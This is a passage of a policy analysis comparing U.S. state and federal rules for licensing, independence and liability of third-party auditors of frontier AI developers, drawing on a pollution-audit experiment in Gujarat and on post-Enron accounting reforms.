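An IVO can address the same problem by subcontracting. For example, a firm strong in cybersecurity could hire a biology laboratory for part of an assessment. The laboratory would have to meet the same rules on staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole report.

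#### Losing the license

The bill lists six findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a license:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan badly enough to impair its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models it has verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
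- it has failed to comply with its obligations under the bill's section on verification.

The finding about failed models has an exception. Suppose an IVO reports in March that a model's safeguards against nerve agent requests are too weak and recommends adequate fixes. The developer ignores the advice, and the safeguards fail in June. The IVO keeps its license if it can show that it identified the weakness, that its fixes would have worked, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems promptly, but also a reason to report every conceivable problem, since warnings take little effort and any of them could later help protect the license.

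Revoking an IVO's license because its methods are found to be obsolete is unusual and probably necessary. An IVO could do everything it promised and still lose its license because its tests no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

I would worry more about how severe the consequences are.

A supplemental report that arrives a day late fails to comply with the bill's obligations, and the bill, read literally, would then require the Under Secretary to revoke the IVO's license. If only three IVOs exist, losing one could leave some of the largest developers without an assessor for months, so the Under Secretary would be tempted not to make a finding of noncompliance. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on when corrective action is required, which might provide a milder penalty.

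#### The June draft and the federal Center

The bill's licensing scheme comes from the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs and periodically relicense them, set their qualifications and standards of practice, review their reports, and suspend or discipline those that broke the rules. The draft authorized $100 million a year for three years for all of the Center's work and let the Center charge fees to IVOs and large developers.

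The draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to use a licensed IVO, both to check compliance and to judge its safeguards. The July bill requires licensed assessors only for very large developers and lets anyone who meets the competence clause do the compliance audit.

The July version is more practical in two respects. The draft had no exception for an IVO whose client ignored its advice, so an honest IVO could arguably have lost its license through its client's negligence. The draft also required developers to hire an IVO within a year of enactment, whether or not the Center had licensed one by then. The July bill instead gives very large developers a year from the date the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity for a client. This avoids an impossible deadline, but the requirement never takes effect if nobody qualifies.

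### California's registry

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only auditors on the Government Operations Agency's new registry to audit controls needed to comply with state law. These audits appear to include outside checks on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, even if the developer requested the check voluntarily.

Registration is mostly paperwork. According to the enacted text in CalMatters, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any certifications, the California laws under which it audits, and a description of itself of up to 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. It may redact trade secrets from that procedure.

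The law requires no examination and lists no grounds for rejecting an unskilled applicant. The agency must post a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The registry is therefore a public directory with a complaints process. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before being removed, the auditor gets notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

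AB 1405's competence requirement, though, is better drafted than the Illinois Act's. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills it needs, including any specialized expertise. A consulting firm that once hired a safety researcher and now sends only generalists would break this rule. The auditor's report must also describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had.

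The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence requirements if they follow their own profession's rules, including the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The same apparently applies to any further professional standards that the agency adopts for other auditors. The AICPA code requires competence, so an accounting firm with no AI specialists should decline the work. The state Board of Accountancy would investigate a complaint that a firm had failed to do so, but frontier AI is far outside the board's usual work.

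The registry may be expensive for what it does. The agency put the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover even the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A big accounting firm could easily afford that, but it could well force a small nonprofit to close.

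### Voluntary designation under SB 813

SB 813 offers auditors a higher status, California IVO. The bill was originally far more ambitious. According to CalMatters, an early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Later versions replaced this with a state commission on AI safety standards, which the legislature also dropped. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

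The remaining provisions are instructions to the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, it must publish application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs, and procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Applicants will submit their qualifications, their proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Grounds for losing the designation include misrepresentations, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

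This resembles the federal license, with two large differences. The enacted text in GovBuddy sets a deadline for the criteria but none for designating anyone, and no developer has to hire a California IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

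The original presumption of reasonable care would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case, so developers have much less reason to pay for certification. The designation might be more useful in Illinois, where a developer could cite it as proof that its auditor has "demonstrated competence".

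| | Competence clause (Illinois Act; FRONTIER Act bill's compliance audit) | Federal IVO license (FRONTIER Act bill) | California registry (AB 1405) | California IVO designation (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government check before the first audit | None | Under Secretary approves the auditor's plan | Auditor files information; no test of skill | Agency applies criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
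| Expertise | Firm has experience of hiring frontier safety experts | Plan lists qualifications of staff and subcontractors | Assigned team has the necessary skills between them | Agency considers whether technical staff are sufficient |
| Loss of status | No procedure in the audit clause | Mandatory revocation on any of six findings | Removal after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Suspension or termination under procedures still to come |
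| Who must hire such an auditor | Large developers | Very large developers | Nobody | Nobody |

### Virginia and the patchwork objection

Virginia may also license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an article by an advocacy group, reports that Virginia legislators enacted HB 797. Like SB 384, it assigns the subject to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which is to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs under a new or existing state agency. The coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

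TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected to this kind of growth when it opposed SB 813. It pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut, and argued that developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible. Because AI companies operate globally, TechNet thought California should align with national and international standards instead of writing its own.

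Supporters replied that there was hardly anything to align with. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that no reliable standards existed for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that California would supply the missing baseline. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, called the registry and the IVO bill "complementary".

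The legislature gave TechNet part of what it wanted. The final SB 813 has no state definition of systems that "substantially exceed" legal requirements, which TechNet had complained about. The agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and let auditors reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

For auditor qualifications, the objection seems to me overstated.

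A firm can register in California, work in Illinois and hold a federal license at the same time, because none of these regimes forbids what another requires. The burden is duplicate fees and forms. TechNet's worry would become serious if states began to prescribe different tests, since a model might pass in one state and fail in another.

### Whether "generally accepted auditing standards" exist

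The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from accounting, where it refers to the AICPA's rules on how to plan an audit of financial statements, gather evidence and document it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so it could mean the accountants' rules, applied by analogy, or whatever standards frontier AI auditors come to accept.

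An auditor could check some commitments using accountants' methods. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its security team will approve every release. The auditor lists the year's 14 releases, asks for 14 signed approvals and receives 12. This requires care but no knowledge of AI. Suppose the developer also promises "rigorous" efforts to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and its staff spent half an hour on it. The auditor would need to understand frontier models to judge whether that was rigorous, because accounting standards don't cover the question.

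Nothing comparable seems to exist yet for the second kind of question. The Transparency Coalition calls the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the only generally recognized framework of its type. It is voluntary and meant to help organizations build and use AI responsibly, so it is a guide for the company under audit more than for the auditor.

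Other legislators appear to have noticed the problem. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Under the June federal draft, the Center had to take account of "relevant standards and best practices" when setting audit requirements. The corresponding passage in the July bill refers instead to "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", and the bill's compliance audit clause uses the same phrase in place of the Illinois wording.

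Government bodies may fill part of the gap. California's agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups are to identify standards and help develop the criteria for IVOs, but their task doesn't extend to writing an audit manual. The FRONTIER Act bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for federal IVO assessments, but not for the compliance audits of smaller developers. The California Chamber of Commerce noted that established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts over many years, which suggests that standards may not be ready by January 2028.

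The first Illinois auditors will therefore probably have to devise much of their own method. Their reports must describe it, so other auditors can copy the parts that work and critics can point out flaws. Accepted practice could develop this way within a few years, but the early audits will be hard to compare.

### How many auditors there could be

There seems to be no reliable count of qualified firms, and the number depends heavily on which legal test applies. Almost any large accounting or consulting firm could qualify under the Illinois clause by hiring a few specialists. Under the federal license, the number might be very small at first. The license requires independence from the AI industry as a whole, which could exclude testing companies that get their income from developers, depending on how strictly the Under Secretary defines independence.

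Demand for audits will be small too, since few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year. Half a dozen competent firms might be enough, but developers and regulators would have little choice when one of them has a conflict of interest or loses its license.

A few provisions of the FRONTIER Act bill would help increase the supply of IVOs. Subcontracting would let an IVO start without its own experts in every field. Licensed IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, with an exception for willful misconduct, so one disaster would be less likely to bankrupt them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others from entering the market.

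Anthropic has proposed going further by using government money or a pooled fund to pay evaluators and help new organizations enter the field. California's two laws provide no such money. To be ready for Illinois's audits in 2028, an auditor will have to hire scarce experts in 2027, before any developer is required to become a client.

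## How the laws keep auditors independent of the companies they audit

An AI auditor may have to criticize the developer that hires it. The developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire it again the next year. The laws allow this arrangement but place some limits on it, mostly through rules on ownership and pay.

### Ownership and pay

The Illinois General Assembly wrote three rules for auditor independence. A large developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a "financial interest" in the other. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts that staff working on the audit have. The FRONTIER Act bill repeats all three rules nearly word for word for its yearly compliance audit.

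The laws clearly prohibit some arrangements. An auditor can't own shares in its client, the client can't own part of the auditor, and a contract can't pay the auditor $1 million plus a $500,000 bonus for a clean report.

Neither text defines "financial interest", though, and the ban may miss some conflicts. If one venture capital fund owns a tenth of the developer and a third of the auditor, the ban doesn't seem to apply, because neither company has a stake in the other. Yet the auditor's biggest owner would lose money if the report hurt the developer. A lead auditor who personally owns shares in the developer can probably also go ahead as long as the report mentions them, because the ban refers to the auditing firm and only the disclosure rule refers to its staff. Readers who see that disclosure can do little about the conflict except trust the report less.

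Anthropic's policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, proposes a stricter rule for individuals. It would bar the evaluator from having a financial interest in the developer and also require the people conducting the review to be free of major conflicts.

### What a federal IVO would have to show

The bill sets stricter requirements for federal IVOs, which would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. License applicants would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry as well as of their own clients. IVOs would report their sources of funding and revenue, and would audit their own staff and leadership for independence. The lead partner would certify in each report that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them.

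It makes sense for an independence rule to cover the whole industry, because an assessor with money from one developer might be too lenient with that developer but might also be unfairly hard on its rivals. A rule that covered only the assessor's clients would not address unfairness to rivals.

An IVO's customers would be the very large developers, of which there are probably only about five. Unless an IVO has generous donors, most of its income would come from the industry it is supposed to be independent of. An IVO that earned 60% of its revenue from one developer would have to report this, but the bill sets no limit, so the Under Secretary would have to decide how much is too much.

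The bill's bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on results appear only in its clause on compliance audits, not in its section on IVOs. The Under Secretary's regulations would almost certainly apply them to IVOs too, but Congress could ensure this by adding one sentence to the bill.

### California's rules for registered auditors

AB 1405, the California law that creates a registry of AI auditors, has the most detailed independence rules of any law or bill compared here. According to the enacted text in CalMatters, an auditor may not do an audit if it has any financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. A shared owner, like the venture fund above, could well count as such a relationship, but reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count by itself.

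The law also has specific rules about work and jobs:

- An auditor can't evaluate its own work, such as a safety process that it designed or ran for the company.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- An auditor can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

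The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited. Earlier versions barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The final law lets them seek a job there as soon as they finish, so an auditor who plans to do so has a reason to please the company during the audit. There is a decent argument for the change, since few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them and some would refuse the work if they had to wait a year before joining the company.

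AB 1405 also bars auditing firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations of the law to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that runs the registry. If a partner softened a finding to keep a client, the junior employee who wrote the original version could report it. The Illinois Act's whistleblower rules protect developers' employees but not auditors' employees.

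None of this will apply to the Illinois audits, because AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed to comply with California law.

### Consulting, rotation and replacement

| | Illinois audit | Compliance audit (FRONTIER Act bill) | Federal IVO (FRONTIER Act bill) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the audited company |
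| Financial interest | Ban in both directions | Ban in both directions | Up to regulations | Ban if likely to impair independence |
| Pay that depends on results | Ban | Ban | Up to regulations | No specific rule |
| Conflicts of interest in the report | Disclosure | Disclosure | Certification that there are none | No specific rule |
| Consulting for the same company | No limit | No limit | Up to regulations | No auditing of own work |
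| Change of auditor after some years | No rule | No rule | Up to regulations | No rule |
| Staff moving between the two | No rule | No rule | Up to regulations | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former employees |

The Illinois Act lets a developer pay an auditor "for its services" and doesn't limit those services to auditing. A firm could charge $10 million to design the developer's security program, then $500,000 for an audit that covers that program. The state could argue that the design contract is a financial interest in the developer, but the Act expressly permits payment for services, which makes that argument harder.

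The ban on conditional pay also doesn't stop a developer that dislikes a report from hiring a different auditor the next year, and auditors know this even if it isn't written down.

A developer may be able to switch auditors during an audit. The Illinois Act requires it to publish a report only if it has received one. If it sees a worrying draft and dismisses the auditor before the final version arrives, it can argue that it has nothing to publish. It could then hire a second firm and publish only that firm's findings. The Act does not require it to tell the state about the first firm.

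Federal IVOs would be harder to silence in this way. At least every six months, an IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and it could refer violations to the U.S. attorney general. The developer could still move to a more lenient IVO afterwards.

The threat of replacement matters more to an auditor with few clients. A big accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one AI company, but a specialist laboratory with two equal clients would lose half its revenue if one left. So the firms that know most about frontier models may be least able to displease a developer, and none of these laws deals with that directly.

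### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from pollution audits in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state environmental regulator in Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been hiring private auditors to measure their emissions, as a court had ordered. The system had safeguards that the Illinois Act lacks. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some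 auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
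3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Backchecks at plants under the old system showed that 29% of audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. A suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to falsely report compliance.

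Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's pollution readings under the two systems, they still found higher, more truthful readings at the plants under the new one. The same firms behaved differently when the plant no longer hired and paid them, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

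The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

### How far the comparison goes

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable despite the backchecks, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. The results therefore don't establish that random assignment alone would reduce false AI audits by 80%.

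Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the two numbers. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked this way, such as the number of signed security approvals. But if two auditors disagree about whether a developer's testing was "rigorous", no measurement can show which of them is right. It would be difficult to pay auditors for accuracy on such questions.

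Random assignment is also harder when there are few auditors and developers. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. With five developers and three qualified auditors, random assignment might send a cybersecurity firm to examine a biology program, or exclude the only firm without a conflict of interest. Developers would also object, with some reason, to letting an auditor they didn't choose into systems that foreign spies want to reach.

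Even so, the experiment is evidence against the Illinois approach. Gujarat's written rules were in some ways stricter than Illinois's, but they failed because plants still chose and paid their auditors. The Illinois Act includes none of the four changes the researchers tested.

The FRONTIER Act bill has something close to a backcheck. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do this work, which would make it a real check on the first. But the bill doesn't require any such assessments, so an IVO might go years without having its work checked. Requiring an outside team to repeat a random fifth of each IVO's tests every year would be closer to the Gujarat design, and would still let developers choose their IVOs.

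Monitoring audit prices could also help. In Gujarat, fees below the cost of the measurements were a clear warning sign. Neither the Illinois Act nor the bill requires developers to disclose what they pay for a compliance audit, though the reports on IVOs' revenue might give the Under Secretary some idea of what assessments cost.

### What changed after Enron

Financial regulators faced a similar problem and continued to let companies pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

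The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 responded with rules that would fill several blanks in the table above. It bans auditors from selling several kinds of consulting, including financial system design, to the listed companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. The act also created an oversight board that inspects audit firms and can fine them.

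Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress left this requirement out of the act.

The most useful rule to copy may be an older one from the same commission, which requires a listed company that changes auditors to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. A similar rule in Illinois would cost almost nothing and would expose a developer that dismissed an auditor over an unfavorable draft report. The consulting ban would also be fairly easy to copy. Requiring developers to change audit firms every few years would be harder while so few firms are qualified, but a large firm could at least change the lead auditor.

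The licensing scheme in the FRONTIER Act bill moves partway toward the oversight board. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), published in a trade magazine for accountants, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

### Immunity for federal IVOs

An auditor that can lose money for doing bad work has a reason to resist a client who wants a favorable report. Lawsuits can create that risk, but the FRONTIER Act bill would remove most of it for federal IVOs. If a catastrophic risk from a model that an IVO assessed materialized, nobody could sue the IVO for the resulting losses under federal or state law, provided it was licensed at the time of the assessment.

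The one exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and despite an obvious risk that made harm highly probable. The plaintiff would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the regulations and the Under Secretary's guidelines could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

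The exception doesn't cover property damage. If a model shut down a power grid and caused $3 billion in damage without hurting anyone, the property owners couldn't sue the IVO even if it had faked its tests. Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention the immunity in its summary of the bill.

The case for immunity is that no sensible assessor would enter the market without it. An assessor might earn a few million dollars a year from a client whose model could cause billions in damage, and insurers have almost no history to use in pricing that risk. An IVO that feared ruinous lawsuits might also call every model unsafe, which would protect it in court but give the government no useful information.

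The argument against immunity is that people take less care when someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. Immunity also removes the role of insurers, who might otherwise inspect an IVO's methods before agreeing to cover it.

Both sides may overrate lawsuits. Suppose an IVO can save $1 million by skipping some tests, but that doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $5 billion. The expected harm is $5 million, so it should run the tests. But an IVO with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so even with full liability its expected loss is only $50,000, and it would save money by skipping the tests. Liability would change the decision only if the IVO also had to carry a great deal of insurance.

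Losing the license is no better a deterrent if it happens only after a catastrophe. If the license is worth $20 million in future profits, the expected loss is $20,000. But if a backcheck had a 20% chance of exposing the missing tests and costing the IVO its license, the expected loss would be $4 million, and running the tests would clearly pay. If Congress wants to keep the immunity, it could reasonably require regular backchecks in exchange.

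The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO model and sponsored California's SB 813, relies on competition among verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" and on the threat of revocation. It praises the bill for letting the government revoke an IVO's license when its work fails in practice. Competition can improve testing methods, as Fathom hopes, but much of the competition among audit firms in Gujarat was over price and leniency. Revocation would have to be a credible threat well before a disaster to keep AI verifiers from competing in the same way.

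The immunity covers licensed IVOs but not ordinary compliance auditors. The Illinois Act gives its auditors no immunity either, and it preserves people's rights under other laws, so someone harmed by a model could try to sue a careless auditor.

### What happens to an auditor that lies

The FRONTIER Act bill says an IVO may not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report or opinion, but the section sets no fine for an IVO that does. Its fines apply only to developers. A developer that misrepresents its response to an assessment could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continues.

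The bill's main penalty for an IVO that lies is losing its license. The U.S. attorney general might also be able to get a court order against it. The bill allows injunctions to ensure compliance with the whole section, but that power appears under the heading "Developer violations". A separate, general federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and willfully to a federal agency about something material. That law would probably apply because IVOs would send their reports to the Under Secretary. The immunity wouldn't block a prosecution because it covers only claims for losses.

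The misrepresentation ban and the criminal law apply only if the IVO knew that it was misleading the government. Revocation requires neither that knowledge nor any wrongdoing. An IVO can lose its license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that the developer ignored its advice. But somebody has to notice the weak safeguards first, so an IVO that gradually becomes slightly too lenient with its best client could keep its license for years.

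Illinois does not license AI auditors, and the Act's ban on false statements covers only developers. An auditor that signs a false report there would risk liability under ordinary fraud law and damage to its reputation. In California, a dishonest auditor could also lose its place on the registry.

### The yearly report to Congress

In its yearly report on the IVO market, the Government Accountability Office would also have to evaluate how independent IVOs are of the AI industry, identify anything that threatens their independence and recommend changes to law or policy. The report would go to the House and Senate commerce committees.

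A yearly study could show patterns that no single audit reveals, such as three IVOs each earning most of their income from one developer, or their senior staff repeatedly leaving for jobs at the companies they had assessed. The Under Secretary would already hold much of the data, because IVOs would have to report their funding. But the study covers only licensed IVOs, so nobody would examine the compliance auditors in the same way.

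The first report would probably come too early to be very informative, because it would be due a year after the bill became law, before any developer had to hire an IVO. The office might therefore have to judge the independence of IVOs that didn't yet have any clients.

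## Whether an audit tests compliance or adequate safety

A skilled, independent and honest auditor can still miss a dangerous model if the audit covers only whether the company kept its promises. Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and add safeguards if it scores above 90%. A model scores 85%, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. The company would pass a compliance audit, but an auditor assessing whether the safeguards were adequate would have to consider whether 90% was a sensible threshold, and might conclude that the model needed more protection.

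Illinois will require only a compliance audit, while the FRONTIER Act bill would add an adequacy assessment for very large developers.

### What a compliance auditor checks

Under the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which also covers transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements about catastrophic risk. The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act bill covers only whether the developer followed its framework.

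The Illinois section includes the ban on false statements, so an auditor there arguably has to compare the company's published test results with its internal records. If staff ran a hacking test five times and published only the lowest score, that comparison would reveal the other four. The federal auditor could skip this comparison unless the framework itself promised honest reporting. Congress could fix this by extending the audit to the bill's whole section on transparency.

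Neither text defines "substantially". Suppose a company kept 38 of the 40 commitments in its framework, but finished its yearly review three weeks late and never ran the biological weapons test on one of its models. It kept 95% of its commitments, but the missing test may have been the most important one. The auditor has to describe only "material" deviations, and so also decides which failures the public will read about. Illinois's penalty clause is stricter. It covers any failure by a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a company could receive a favorable audit and still owe a fine.

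Neither compliance audit requires the auditor to judge whether the safeguards work. Illinois comes closest, since one of its framework topics is reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" before a release. An auditor can confirm that this review took place and that the right people attended without having to decide whether their conclusion was right.

Another gap in the federal bill is that the compliance auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether that framework meets the minimum requirements the Under Secretary would set. For developers that are large but not very large, the government's own staff would have to check the framework against those requirements.

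Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends reserving the fuller assessment for the biggest companies. He compares the two audits to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the prompt, but judging the argument takes real work. His point about the extra work is reasonable, but the analogy makes the compliance audit look better than it is. The professor sets the essay prompt, whereas a developer writes its own framework and might choose commitments that are easy to meet.

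King also finds a gap in who gets the fuller assessment. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue threshold and the spending threshold, so a research company with nothing to sell yet could spend well over $10 billion without qualifying. With no revenue, it would also escape the compliance audit. King wants Congress to count a developer as very large if it passes either threshold.

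### What each report must contain

The Illinois audit report and the federal compliance report have almost identical contents. A federal IVO's report differs in most respects.

| | Compliance audit report (Illinois Act; FRONTIER Act bill) | Federal IVO's assessment report (FRONTIER Act bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Whether the developer substantially complied | Whether the framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
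| Problems | Material deviations, with an explanation and the rationale for each | Any failure, deficiency or material weakness |
| Recommendations | Ways to improve compliance | Corrective actions necessary for acceptable risk mitigation |
| Internal controls | Detailed assessment, including the authority of senior staff in charge | Part of the assessment of governance |
| Methods | Methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | Scope, period covered, materials reviewed and methods |
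| Limits on the work | No requirement | Any limits on the IVO's ability to assess the framework |
| People and conflicts | List of staff, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them | Certification that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead partner certifies that the report is accurate, omits nothing material and follows the regulations |

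The entry on internal controls lets a compliance auditor make some judgments about adequacy. For example, if one executive can waive any safety test without telling anyone, the auditor can call that a weak control even if the executive has never waived one. These judgments concern how the company is managed, not how dangerous its models are.

A federal IVO would probably have to judge compliance as well. The bill requires the developer's later report to the Under Secretary to summarize the IVO's "determination" on whether the developer followed its framework. It doesn't list that determination among the required contents of the IVO's own report, which looks like a drafting slip. Very large developers would still need the yearly compliance audit, so two outside firms might examine the same records and disagree.

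### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill's standard for judging adequacy is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Office of Rep. Trahan calls the benchmark for IVO assessments. Safeguards meet this standard if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

The most natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. Multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause, and see whether the result is smaller than the benefits. Suppose a model will bring $40 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. (The U.S. Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million, so a loss of this size would correspond to about 770,000 deaths.)

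| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Benefits minus expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $30 billion | Acceptable |
| 0.4% | $40 billion | Zero | Break-even |
| 1% | $100 billion | −$60 billion | Not acceptable |

The verdict flips at 0.4%, which is $40 billion divided by $10 trillion.

By the same arithmetic, the standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits were $1 trillion, the model would pass with any probability of catastrophe below 10%, a risk that most people would presumably refuse to accept. The standard also weighs every kind of anticipated benefit against only catastrophic risks, so displacing workers or helping thousands of small-time fraudsters would not count against a model.

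The standard also does not require cheap improvements. If the probability is 0.3% and a $1 million safeguard would cut it to 0.1%, the safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $20 billion. But the model already passes at 0.3%, and the IVO only has to recommend corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation. A better rule would also require any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost.

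The result depends heavily on which catastrophe the assessor considers. Human extinction would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion at $13 million a life, even ignoring future generations. A model with $40 billion in benefits would then fail if the probability of extinction exceeded about one in 2.6 million. An IVO that takes extinction seriously and one that dismisses it could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

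### What could separate 0.1% from 1%

In the example, a model with a 0.1% risk is clearly acceptable and one with a 1% risk clearly isn't. An IVO would need evidence that distinguishes them.

Repeated trials can't establish the risk of releasing a model, because a company releases each model once and the next model is different. It would take about 750 releases without a catastrophe to give 95% confidence that the risk per release was below 0.4%.

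The record of earlier models is very weak evidence of how risky a new release is. Suppose developers have released 30 comparable models without a catastrophe. If each release carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of this record would be 97%. If each carried a 1% risk, it would still be 74%. An assessor who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should now put about 57% on the lower one, up from 50%.

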